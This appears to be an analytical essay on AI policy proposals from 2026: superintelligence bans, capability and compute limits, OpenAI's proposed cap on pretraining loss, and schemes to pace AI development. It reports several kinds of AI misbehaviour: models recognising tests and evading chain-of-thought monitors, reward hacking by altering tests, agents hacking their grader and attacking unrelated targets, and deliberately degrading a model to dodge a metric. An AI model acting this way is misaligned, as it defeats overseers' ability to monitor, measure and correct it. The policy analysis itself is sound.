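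The vaguest trait may be the most important politically. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, and hoped Republicans might support it. The full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and the trait closest to it depends partly on the word "greatly". The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research. According to Reason, people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly", though "automate" has no such qualifier.

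The bill's capability limit is permanent, but for the short term its sponsors fell back on compute. The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, about half of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, a licensing system that requires the safety standard that is still missing.

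Several employees of AI companies supported Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Neither bill has become law. The MP Ben Lake secured time in the Commons on 26 October to press for restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

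An earlier Senate bill shows that a vague definition can be good enough for a milder rule. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. The bill describes superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape control. If officials apply that description too broadly, a developer undergoes an unnecessary evaluation, whereas a similar mistake under the Sanders bill could send somebody to prison for up to 20 years.

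### Banning the attempt

In March 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen looked for a workable ban in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asking what a government would write if it had the political support to stop research aimed at systems more generally capable than humanity. Benson-Tilsen excluded rules that only slow AI down in general, such as chip export controls, inspections of large clusters and evaluations of commercial products. Benson-Tilsen asked five to ten people, some of whom knew about policy, and none had thought about the question.

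The essay suggests three possible offences: writing an AGI, paying someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one, and conspiring to write one. The last two depend on what people intend, so a court could apply them before any dangerous system existed and without testing a model. Courts already judge intent in murder trials, and the authorities would presumably act against a company founded to blow up a city with a nuclear bomb before it bought uranium.

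In 2024 and 2025 the evidence of intent would have been unusually good, because companies announced their aim in public. But that aim was legal then, and after a ban the same team could describe its work as a scientific assistant. Benson-Tilsen saw that the definition would have to include a "generalist scientist tool-AI" even if its makers insisted that it only thought and never acted. Such a ban might still slow the field, because researchers want to publish and most want society to regard their work as good or at least neutral. According to the essay, laws against hacking have presumably protected some school grade databases, while software piracy continues on a large scale. Partial compliance of this kind would not much reassure someone who fears that a single violation could be fatal.

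### Hernández's argument

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, answered Benson-Tilsen in September 2025, a month before the statement. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernández (2025) objects to proposals that ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction. If the outcome defines the offence, a court can't establish that anyone has committed it until the outcome has occurred, and no court would exist after an extinction. A useful ban therefore has to apply earlier, by naming the features that make the catastrophe possible and holding developers liable for them, whatever they intended.

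The strict form of the argument is a little too strong, because a law against AI that *could* cause extinction does apply before anyone dies. But to enforce it, a prosecutor would have to prove a prediction about a system that has done no harm, while the company's own experts argued the opposite. Hernández's practical conclusion still holds, because the prosecutor would need something observable to cite.

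Hernández gives several examples of laws that work this way. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. European product liability law holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product however careful it was. American export controls penalise the supply of restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Only export control is close to what an AGI ban needs, since it relies on lists of restricted items. Data protection law requires "appropriate" security, which is as open to interpretation as "safe", and product liability usually begins after someone has suffered damage.

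The main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Hernández writes that governments settled on specific limits rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". The limits refer to zero-yield tests, quantities of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the essay suggests limits on autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, but only as illustrations. It dismisses compute caps as a blunt proxy that policymakers will choose if nobody offers them anything better.

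The nuclear precedent supports naming measurable precursors in general, but it gives more support to the compute caps that Hernández dislikes than to the proposed capabilities. Kilograms of plutonium are an input, much more like FLOP than like deception. Not all of these numbers mark prohibitions, either. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how much missing material should alarm them, and the missile figures come from export guidelines. The numbers are useful because people can weigh metal and measure range, but nobody has a comparable scale for deception.

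Hernández also rejects Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that vague terms may be tolerable because courts handle them all the time. Hernández argues that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a death was murder or manslaughter, and that companies treat vague rules differently than individuals do. Multinationals minimize their taxes as far as the law allows, keep audited books to prove they comply, and avoid perhaps 80 percent of what the law meant them to pay. Hernández expected an AGI ban to copy the EU's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring but lets companies develop the systems internally and punishes violations mainly with fines. The Sanders bill is tougher than Hernández predicted. It covers development and possession, and makes companies subject to what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

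### Replies

One reader thought Hernández was asking campaigners to do a legislator's job. The reader argued that people can demand a ban on AGI with a slogan and leave the details for later, as with the American ban on assault weapons, which had a simple title but a long list of forbidden features in its text. Hernández agreed that campaigns may focus on extinction, but said that a campaigner who is asked by a lawmaker what exactly to prohibit needs to do more than repeat the slogan. Some members of the campaign group PauseAI had done better by explaining that they wanted to stop at the current level of capability.

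That answer seems right for the 2025 statement. Its thirty words gave legislators a purpose, and within a year Sanders and Casar had a draft bill with a list of precursors, much as Hernández recommended. But the list covered existing products. The statement could work as a slogan without those details, but its supporters had not agreed on them, and some may have had a different law in mind when they signed.

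Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the assault weapons ban. The ban was meant to reduce deaths, but lawmakers had to keep hunting rifles legal, including some more powerful than the rifles they banned. The features they listed were therefore largely cosmetic. Precisely defined precursors to superintelligence can likewise be easy to check but have little to do with the danger. The reader preferred a list of forbidden activities enforced by the United States and China, with a warning that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernández replied that company lawyers will look for a way around whatever text governments sign. People involved in drafting the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI had complained to Hernández that companies' objections kept weakening it.

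A third reader doubted that proposals for a ban usually define AGI by extinction, because most of the proposals they had heard of limited training compute or GPUs. Hernández conceded that the claim was too broad and applied mainly to public advocacy, and accepted that a hard limit on GPUs is imperfect but at least workable. One commenter on Hernández's own copy of the essay proposed banning models that have more than 10^12 parameters, are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or are expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent in 2023. The commenter admitted that these limits might be far too strict or too lax, and preferred to err on the strict side. A reader of the other copy also argued for starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

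One person, who works in Tokyo, replied by defending vague lines. According to this person, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated their spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Companies stay further from the line because they can't tell where it is. This approach might suit an agency that approves or rejects training runs, but it fits badly with prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

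### A capability line as a statute

Suppose a legislature tries to be precise and writes:

*No person shall train an AI system that performs at or above the level of the median qualified professional on 90 percent or more of the tasks in Schedule 1.*

This is much clearer than "superintelligence", and most people could understand why someone might want it. Finding the medians would be expensive, since a regulator that wants 30 professionals to attempt each of 1,000 tasks in Schedule 1 has to organise 30,000 attempts. Choosing the tasks is harder, because each one counts equally. Adding 200 tasks in translation and removing 200 in laboratory biology could move a system across the line with no change in how dangerous it is.

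The harder problem is that the developer has to obey the law before the system exists. The only scores available come from earlier models. Say that a company has trained models with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and that they reached the professional level on 40, 55 and 70 percent of the tasks. (All these numbers are invented.) The company can draw a line through them and forecast the score S of a larger run:

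S(C) = 70 + 15 × log₁₀(C / 10^25).

A run of 10^26 FLOP should then score 85, which is legal. But such forecasts are often wrong. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the run has about a one in four chance of scoring 90 or more. The company therefore needs to know how large a chance the law allows, because that determines how much compute it may use for training.

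| Tolerated chance of crossing the line | Highest lawful forecast | Largest lawful run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10% | 80 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 71 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The statute doesn't mention computation, but before training begins, the company's only way to comply is to keep the run below some number of FLOP. That number depends on how large a chance of error is acceptable, which the legislature didn't specify. The Sanders bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations, and recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, so a jury would have to decide whether a one-in-four chance was substantial.

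The Sanders bill also counts what a system could do after easy modification, so the developer would have to forecast how much tools, further training and longer computation on each question would improve the system. If those might add 10 points, the largest lawful run in the bottom row falls to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A straight line fitted to three models' results can fail completely as a forecast when an ability appears suddenly.

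The company could test the model at intervals during training and stop when the score gets close to 90. This is the best defence of a capability line, because it replaces a long forecast with a series of short ones. (OpenAI later proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which developers can track continuously.) Testing at intervals works if abilities grow smoothly and the partly trained model is safe to test. It doesn't help with abilities that users discover after release, because by then the developer has already broken the law by building the system.

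Algorithmic progress doesn't loosen the capability line, which gives it one clear advantage over a fixed compute cap. If the company finds a method that adds 15 points at every size, its forecasts rise and its largest lawful run shrinks tenfold, without new international negotiations. A more efficient company therefore faces a tighter compute limit than its competitors. But the data behind the forecast belong to the company, which benefits from a low estimate. An inspector can check compliance with a compute cap by counting chips and hours, without relying on a company's forecast.

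### Whether this avoids defining safety

A ban like the statute above partly avoids this, because like any cap it also forbids harmless systems. The term that replaces "safe" is still undefined, but it is easier to define. With enough money and some arbitrary choices, a regulator can write a test of whether a machine outperforms accountants. As Russell's objection implies, similar spending would not produce a test of whether the machine will remain under control.

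The bans proposed so far don't define superintelligence by capability alone. The Sanders bill counts a system as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, which is a judgement about danger. It counts a trait as a precursor if the trait could lead to superintelligence, which is a forecast about research. Deceiving people is bad conduct as well as an ability. An official applying these clauses would need much of the knowledge that a safety standard requires. The 2025 statement's prohibition is closer to a pure capability test, but the conditions for lifting it explicitly include safety.

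Even the precise statute includes a safety claim, because setting the limit at 90 percent implies that a system at 89 percent is tolerable. No test of accountancy can establish that. Voters would understand this limit better than one of 10^25 FLOP, and it would keep its meaning as algorithms improve, but inspectors would still need a compute limit to stop a training run in advance.

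## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

To enforce a capability line like the 90 percent statute, a regulator has to choose the tasks, pay professionals to attempt them, and rely on a developer's forecast. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* basing a limit on pretraining loss, which AI developers already measure in every large training run. He published OpenAI's figures, though companies usually keep such figures secret, and asked competitors to agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

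### How to calculate a loss

At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as p shrinks. The average loss over all the tokens in the passage is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

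Suppose two models read a line of computer code that is four tokens long.

| Token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.66 |

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss, which gives 2.3 for model A and 1.9 for model B. Model A's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Almost 70 percent of its loss comes from the fourth token, to which it assigned a low probability. Testers have to use text that was not in the model's training data, because the model could have memorized a passage it was trained on.

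Pachocki considers this a measure of intelligence because predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a model gives a token probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half takes one bit. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, picking out one token from a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's or GPT-4's takes about 16 bits without any knowledge of the language, and about 11 given how common each token is. Model A needs 1.2 bits. To save the last fractions of a bit, a model's predictions have to reflect things like what a function does or what the programmer is trying to achieve. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that this training produces.

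### A limit that tightens by itself

A loss limit solves the main problem with a fixed compute cap. If algorithmic progress makes each operation g times as useful every year, a run of C operations after t years reaches a loss of about

L = L₀ + a × (C × g^t)^(−b).

Fixing L fixes the product C × g^t, so the largest run a developer may carry out shrinks by a factor of g each year. A compute cap would have to shrink at the same rate, but a limit on loss does this without anyone estimating g or revising the limit. If a company reaches the limit with 10^26 FLOP today and then makes its pretraining three times as efficient, it will reach the limit with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Every developer has to stop at the same loss, however efficient its methods, and a regulator can set the limit without learning any developer's secret methods. An employee of METR, speaking personally, thought loss a much better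 basis for a limit than compute alone, because gains in efficiency seem to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

Developers also track the loss throughout a training run, so a company can stop as the loss approaches the limit, without relying on a long forecast like the one the statute requires. The disadvantage is that an inspector needs the model, or at least the probabilities it gives to each token, whereas compute can be checked by counting chips and hours.

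### OpenAI's curve and the next window

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to about 2.2. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that the models gained new skills as the loss fell, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and, most recently, results on open problems in mathematics.

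Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer.

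Some of the curve's shape could be an artefact. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord was concerned that the sudden steepening came from the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubted it. The token change, at least, came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

Pachocki extrapolates the recent trend and expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. A model at 0.80 would reach 0.70 in less than eight months at the pace that Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, compared with four and a half years at the earlier pace.

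He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as the loss falls, and models to detect more often that someone is testing or training them. Many of these methods rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A monitoring program can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he thought that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then advance faster than monitoring and safety.

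He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Later limits would each have their own condition. Sam Altman supported the idea, called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies meet the commitments on safety standards they had made under the White House Accord that autumn.

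As Stanciuc observes, Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, so the window is not itself the proposed limit. A limit just above 0.70 would fit his reasoning, since it would stop developers before their models gained the unknown capabilities. But 0.70 is just the next part of a trend line, and the data don't show that models become dangerous there.

Pachocki himself names four weaknesses in the proposal. Losses are hard to compare across labs, they are far removed from evaluations that someone could act on, they don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists these four before adding others.

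### Comparing two labs

One problem with comparing models is that average loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose two models each predict the same 1,000-character passage with a total loss of 200. One company splits the passage into 250 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.80. The other splits it into 290 and reports 0.69, which puts its model inside Pachocki's window even though it predicts no better.

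David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raised this objection on the day the essay appeared. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both companies in the example. Manheim agreed that the wording allowed such a correction, but thought that people acting in good faith would not leave a competitor to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

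Choosing the text is harder than counting its characters. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not the losses themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily assemble a shared test set for all the leading companies. They are probably right, but the third party would have to decide how much of the set should be code, biology or ordinary conversation. A model can predict one kind of text much better than another, so the mixture affects which company reaches the limit first, much as the choice of tasks did in the 90 percent statute. The companies would also have to keep the text out of their training data.

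### What a fall of 0.02 means

Every text is partly unpredictable. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason, and no amount of training will let a model predict which. This unpredictability sets the floor L₀ in the formula, and without knowing L₀, nobody can say how large an improvement a drop in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 is.

If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.30, a model with a loss of 0.70 is 0.40 above it, and a fall to 0.68 closes a twentieth of the gap. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, and no better algorithms, this takes about 2.8 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall closes two fifths of the gap and takes about 27,000 times as much compute. A government that sets the next limit 0.02 lower might therefore be allowing a few months of progress or setting a limit that nobody could reach for many years.

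Inspectors could measure a model's loss to three decimal places, but nobody would know which abilities lay on either side of the limit. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss is also an average that gives most of its weight to common strings of text, so a rare skill, such as finding a flaw in an encryption program, may hardly affect it. The Sanders bill has the opposite problem, because its list of precursors names abilities that people fear but that inspectors can't easily measure.

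Larsen and colleagues think the unknown floor and the distance from practical evaluations matter only for deciding when to slow down, and that the time to do so is clearly now, because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. MIRI argued similarly when it compared its compute limit to braking in fog. This reasoning supports stopping soon, at whatever loss the best model has already reached, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.75 and 0.70.

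### Making a model look worse

A loss limit would give companies a reason to make a powerful model look like a poor predictor, whereas they usually want their models to score well on tests. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss on any text with that letter is infinite.

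Anyone would notice such a crude trick, but a milder version would be enough. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to give such tokens a probability of one in ten billion. Each of them then has a loss of about 23, which adds 0.115 to the average. A model that would otherwise have a loss of 0.69 would have a loss of about 0.80, and hardly any users would notice.

To catch this, auditors would have to read the company's training code and look through its data. They might also have to train the model briefly on ordinary text to reveal what the company had hidden. The model would start to predict Zs again, and its loss would drop. These checks require far more access and skill than reading the loss off a chart. Without such auditors, the limit depends on the companies' good faith.

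Even an honest auditor would find other changes hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, rather than only to predict the next token. Such a model might do worse on the test for legitimate reasons. A company could also leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach it later, so someone would have to define where pretraining ends. A loss limit would probably also need a separate limit on further training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

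Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim agreed that a company could deliberately do this on a particular test set, but considered loss harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues similarly consider a loss limit harder to game than certification based on a promise to write "a viable safety case", because the limit uses a concrete metric. That seems right, since an auditor who suspects that a reported loss is false can retrain the model and measure again, but has no such check on whether an argument for safety was good enough.

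### Equal loss, different abilities

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, four days after Mowshowitz had called on the company to either publish its losses or explain what was wrong with the measure, and he did both. His article gives the loss of Anthropic's models since the first Claude of 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the earlier models and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model. Outsiders could not have known how close either company was to a proposed limit without these figures, so the proposal depends on companies continuing to publish them or showing them to an auditor.

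Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts it to make more attempts like the successful ones. Second, companies can change the measured loss by changing the make-up of the training or the format of the test. Third, a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

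For the first drawback, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with a capability index that Anthropic uses. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and prohibited GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

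These numbers show that models with equal losses can differ in ability, but pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower, so the limit would restrict one source of progress. It is unclear how much progress is possible without lowering the loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate this from reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 75 percent, and the result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. If this result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit could at best roughly halve the speed of AI progress.

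Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over, and the error could be in either direction. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and researchers into the later stages, so progress there might be faster than in his data. On the other hand, developers of open models often train them on the answers of stronger models, and they would lose that help if a limit held back the strongest models.

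Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the limit. A loss limit might therefore be aimed at the wrong stage of training to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid.

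Kaplan's worry about riskier training follows from what the two stages reward. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, most of which people wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results, and a model may get a high score in ways its developer didn't intend, such as changing the test meant to check its code. If a company isn't allowed to make its next model better at predicting text, it would compete mainly by doing more reinforcement learning. The limit could then slow AI down but make each new model harder to trust. How bad that would be depends on how much progress slowed and whether companies used the time to improve their monitoring.

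A regulator could try to close the gap by also limiting the compute used for reinforcement learning. But that brings back the problem of a fixed compute cap, because reinforcement learning has no measure equivalent to pretraining loss. Success depends on the tasks, which each company chooses for itself.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would use several shared measures, which oaoage lists as a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers.

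The overall index would reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which loss does not. The other two measures, evasion of monitoring and research speed, are closer to the dangers people have in mind. A model that can do harmful work without a monitor noticing is worrying whatever its loss, and research speed is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement. But all three are harder to measure than loss. An index has to combine tests that become too easy as models improve, and a company that wants a low score for evasion could test half-heartedly. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires an estimate of how fast the same researchers would have worked without it.

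Kaplan's list also doesn't include a number at which anyone would stop. Pachocki doesn't give a first limit either, but he does describe a single scale on which companies could set one. Before the article appeared, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations over loss without naming a concrete alternative. The article names things to track, which is some progress, but companies would still have to turn them into limits.

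Larsen and colleagues list many faults in the proposal but support it even as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They reply to the objection about reinforcement learning that the limit is incomplete, not harmful, and that companies could add restrictions on later training once they had a first standard. They expect somebody to notice flagrant gaming, after which the standard could be improved. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, because otherwise companies would accumulate methods that the limit kept them from using. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, thinks it a mistake to restrict the capabilities of individual models at all while a company's wider research continues, and Manheim would begin by stopping all training until there were agreed rules.

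### The milestone still to be written

The limit could be stated in one sentence, such as "No company may train a model with a loss below 0.70 on an agreed text" (the figure is illustrative). The condition for exceeding it is a statement about safety, which Pachocki's essay leaves the industry to write.

Taken literally, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could be any new monitoring tool, however poor. A useful milestone would have to state how much misbehaviour the tool must catch, in which models, with how many false alarms, and who runs the test. For example, it could require a monitor to find 99 of every 100 acts of sabotage that testers had planted among a model's records of its work. An inspector could apply that requirement, which is much more definite than "safe and controllable" because people can check the tool's results against known answers.

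Passing the test would be limited evidence that a monitor works on more capable models. Testers can plant only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of, and they can test only models with losses above the limit, since more capable ones aren't allowed to exist yet. Pachocki himself predicts that more capable models will have unfamiliar abilities and will recognise tests more often. A monitor that passes on a model with a loss of 0.71 might therefore fail on one with a loss of 0.69. Even if the monitor works, people also need to be able to stop a model that it catches misbehaving.

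Pachocki seems to expect that passing the milestone will not be enough. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the window, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses them. A company would then need certification twice, before training the more capable model and again before using it, and neither step has a standard yet. According to oaoage, Kaplan admits in his article that a solid science of alignment does not exist and that the evidence so far is preliminary and circumstantial. Stein-Perlman went further and doubted that anyone would soon find a way to get strong evidence that it was safe to resume, even if it were.

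If nobody writes the milestone, the limit should in principle stay where it is, as the prohibition in the 2025 statement would. But governments were meant to enforce that prohibition, while Pachocki's limit is a commitment among companies. As Larsen and colleagues point out, he doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has kept it. The companies would therefore write the milestone and also decide when they had reached it, while each had a model ready to train beyond the limit.

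## Limits on the speed of AI development

Pachocki's limit would hold every company at the same loss until one met a milestone that has not yet been written. Four months earlier, in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for something looser. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

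The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but left open when it should be used. In June, Anthropic had suggested a similar global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the company offered few specifics.

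### What a speed limit would measure

Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, whereas a cap forbids building it. In a debate that Mowshowitz collected in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compared pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off. Another participant liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

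Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) made the same complaint about the whole discussion. As long as nobody knows what pacing involves, opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

A literal speed limit would cap the gain in AI capability per year. To enforce it, a regulator would need a scale on which ten points always represent the same amount of progress, and no such scale exists. The more concrete proposals of autumn 2026 therefore restrict how soon a company may use a new model for AI research, or how much of its computing power it may devote to that research, since both affect the speed of development.

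### Amodei's reasons for slowing down but not stopping

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

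He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

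Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become capable enough to learn from. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

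MIRI's comparison with braking in fog leads to the opposite advice. If the most useful research needs models that are nearly dangerous, a developer who stops far short of that point also stops learning about the danger. The blogger felipecalerof makes this argument in more detail in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* There may be a "critical window" of capability in which preparation does the most good, and a slowdown should extend the time that developers spend in it. A six-month pause before the window opens adds no time within it, and the chips and methods that accumulate during the pause may shorten it. But felipecalerof concedes that nobody can be sure where the window is, and that staying in it without doing useful work could make things worse, because thieves would have more time to steal a valuable model.

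On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. The first reason counts heavily against an American pause but much less against an agreement that includes China, which is the kind MIRI wants. The benefits count against any halt, and to some extent against a slowdown, which could also delay a drug that a patient needs.

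Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether safe development is possible. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it is not, a promise that depends on the company's own judgement about safety.

### Five principles for a law

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Each principle combines something an inspector can check fairly mechanically with something that requires a judgement about safety.

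| Principle | What an inspector can check or measure | What needs a judgement about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training a frontier model or using it internally | Whether the company completed one | Whether it is good enough |
| Testing and auditing by government or licensed outsiders | How the model scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
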